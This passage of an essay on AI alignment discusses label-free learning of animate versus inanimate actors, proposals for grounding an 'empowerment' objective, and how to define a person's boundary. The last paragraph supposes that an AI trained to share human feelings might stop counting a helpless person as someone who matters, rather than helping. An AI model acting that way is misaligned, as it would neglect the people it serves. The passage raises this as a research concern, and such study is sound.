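Treger and Ullman (2025), in *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, tested whether a network would learn to distinguish agents from objects without labels. In their picture sequences, an animate actor, such as a person, goes to the same object as before, even if the object has moved, while an inanimate one, such as a suitcase, returns to the same place. Two otherwise identical networks had to predict where the actor would go next, and one of them was also told whether each actor was "animate" or "inanimate".

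The network with labels reached perfect accuracy, even in a harder version with actors it had never seen. The network without labels reached about 80% with 320 training examples and 87% with 1,280, but only 65% in the harder version, although in principle it could have worked out the distinction from how the actors moved. The training sets were small and the pictures were simple icons, so a network trained on more data might learn the distinction without labels. But here the concept came from the labels, and the researchers had decided which actors were animate.

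Byrnes proposed that researchers teach an AI about empowerment by writing down the formula, giving it a name of its own, and training the AI on many worked examples. Each example involving a person with a phone would have to show whether the phone counted as part of the person. The examples would then serve the same purpose as the human detector that Salge and Polani asked designers to supply.

Cannell calls connecting an AI's objective to the right part of its learned model a "fundamental" problem, and offers only a tentative guess about how brains solve it. A capable AI will probably have concepts for a body, a person with a phone, a family and a company, because each helps to predict something. But even if the AI learns all of them accurately, that doesn't determine which one the empowerment module should use.

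Copying people doesn't determine where a person's boundary lies, because people change the boundary to suit the situation. A driver whose parked car has been struck may say "you hit me", and later tell the insurer that nobody was hurt. An AI could learn both ways of speaking perfectly, but to compute the driver's empowerment it would still need a rule for whether the car's movements count as the driver's actions.

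Training has practical advantages over a written rule. Examples can cover situations that no rule-writer anticipated, and designers can test the result on disputed cases, such as the ten offers, before anyone relies on it. They can also train an assistant to ask the person. But nobody has to state the boundary openly, so a mistaken one may be harder to notice and challenge.

An AI that learns from people may also learn how they exclude one another. Byrnes observed that someone troubled by another person's helplessness can relieve the discomfort by helping, by avoiding the thought, or by no longer counting that person among those who matter. Byrnes saw no clear way to ensure that an AI trained to have similar feelings would choose to help.
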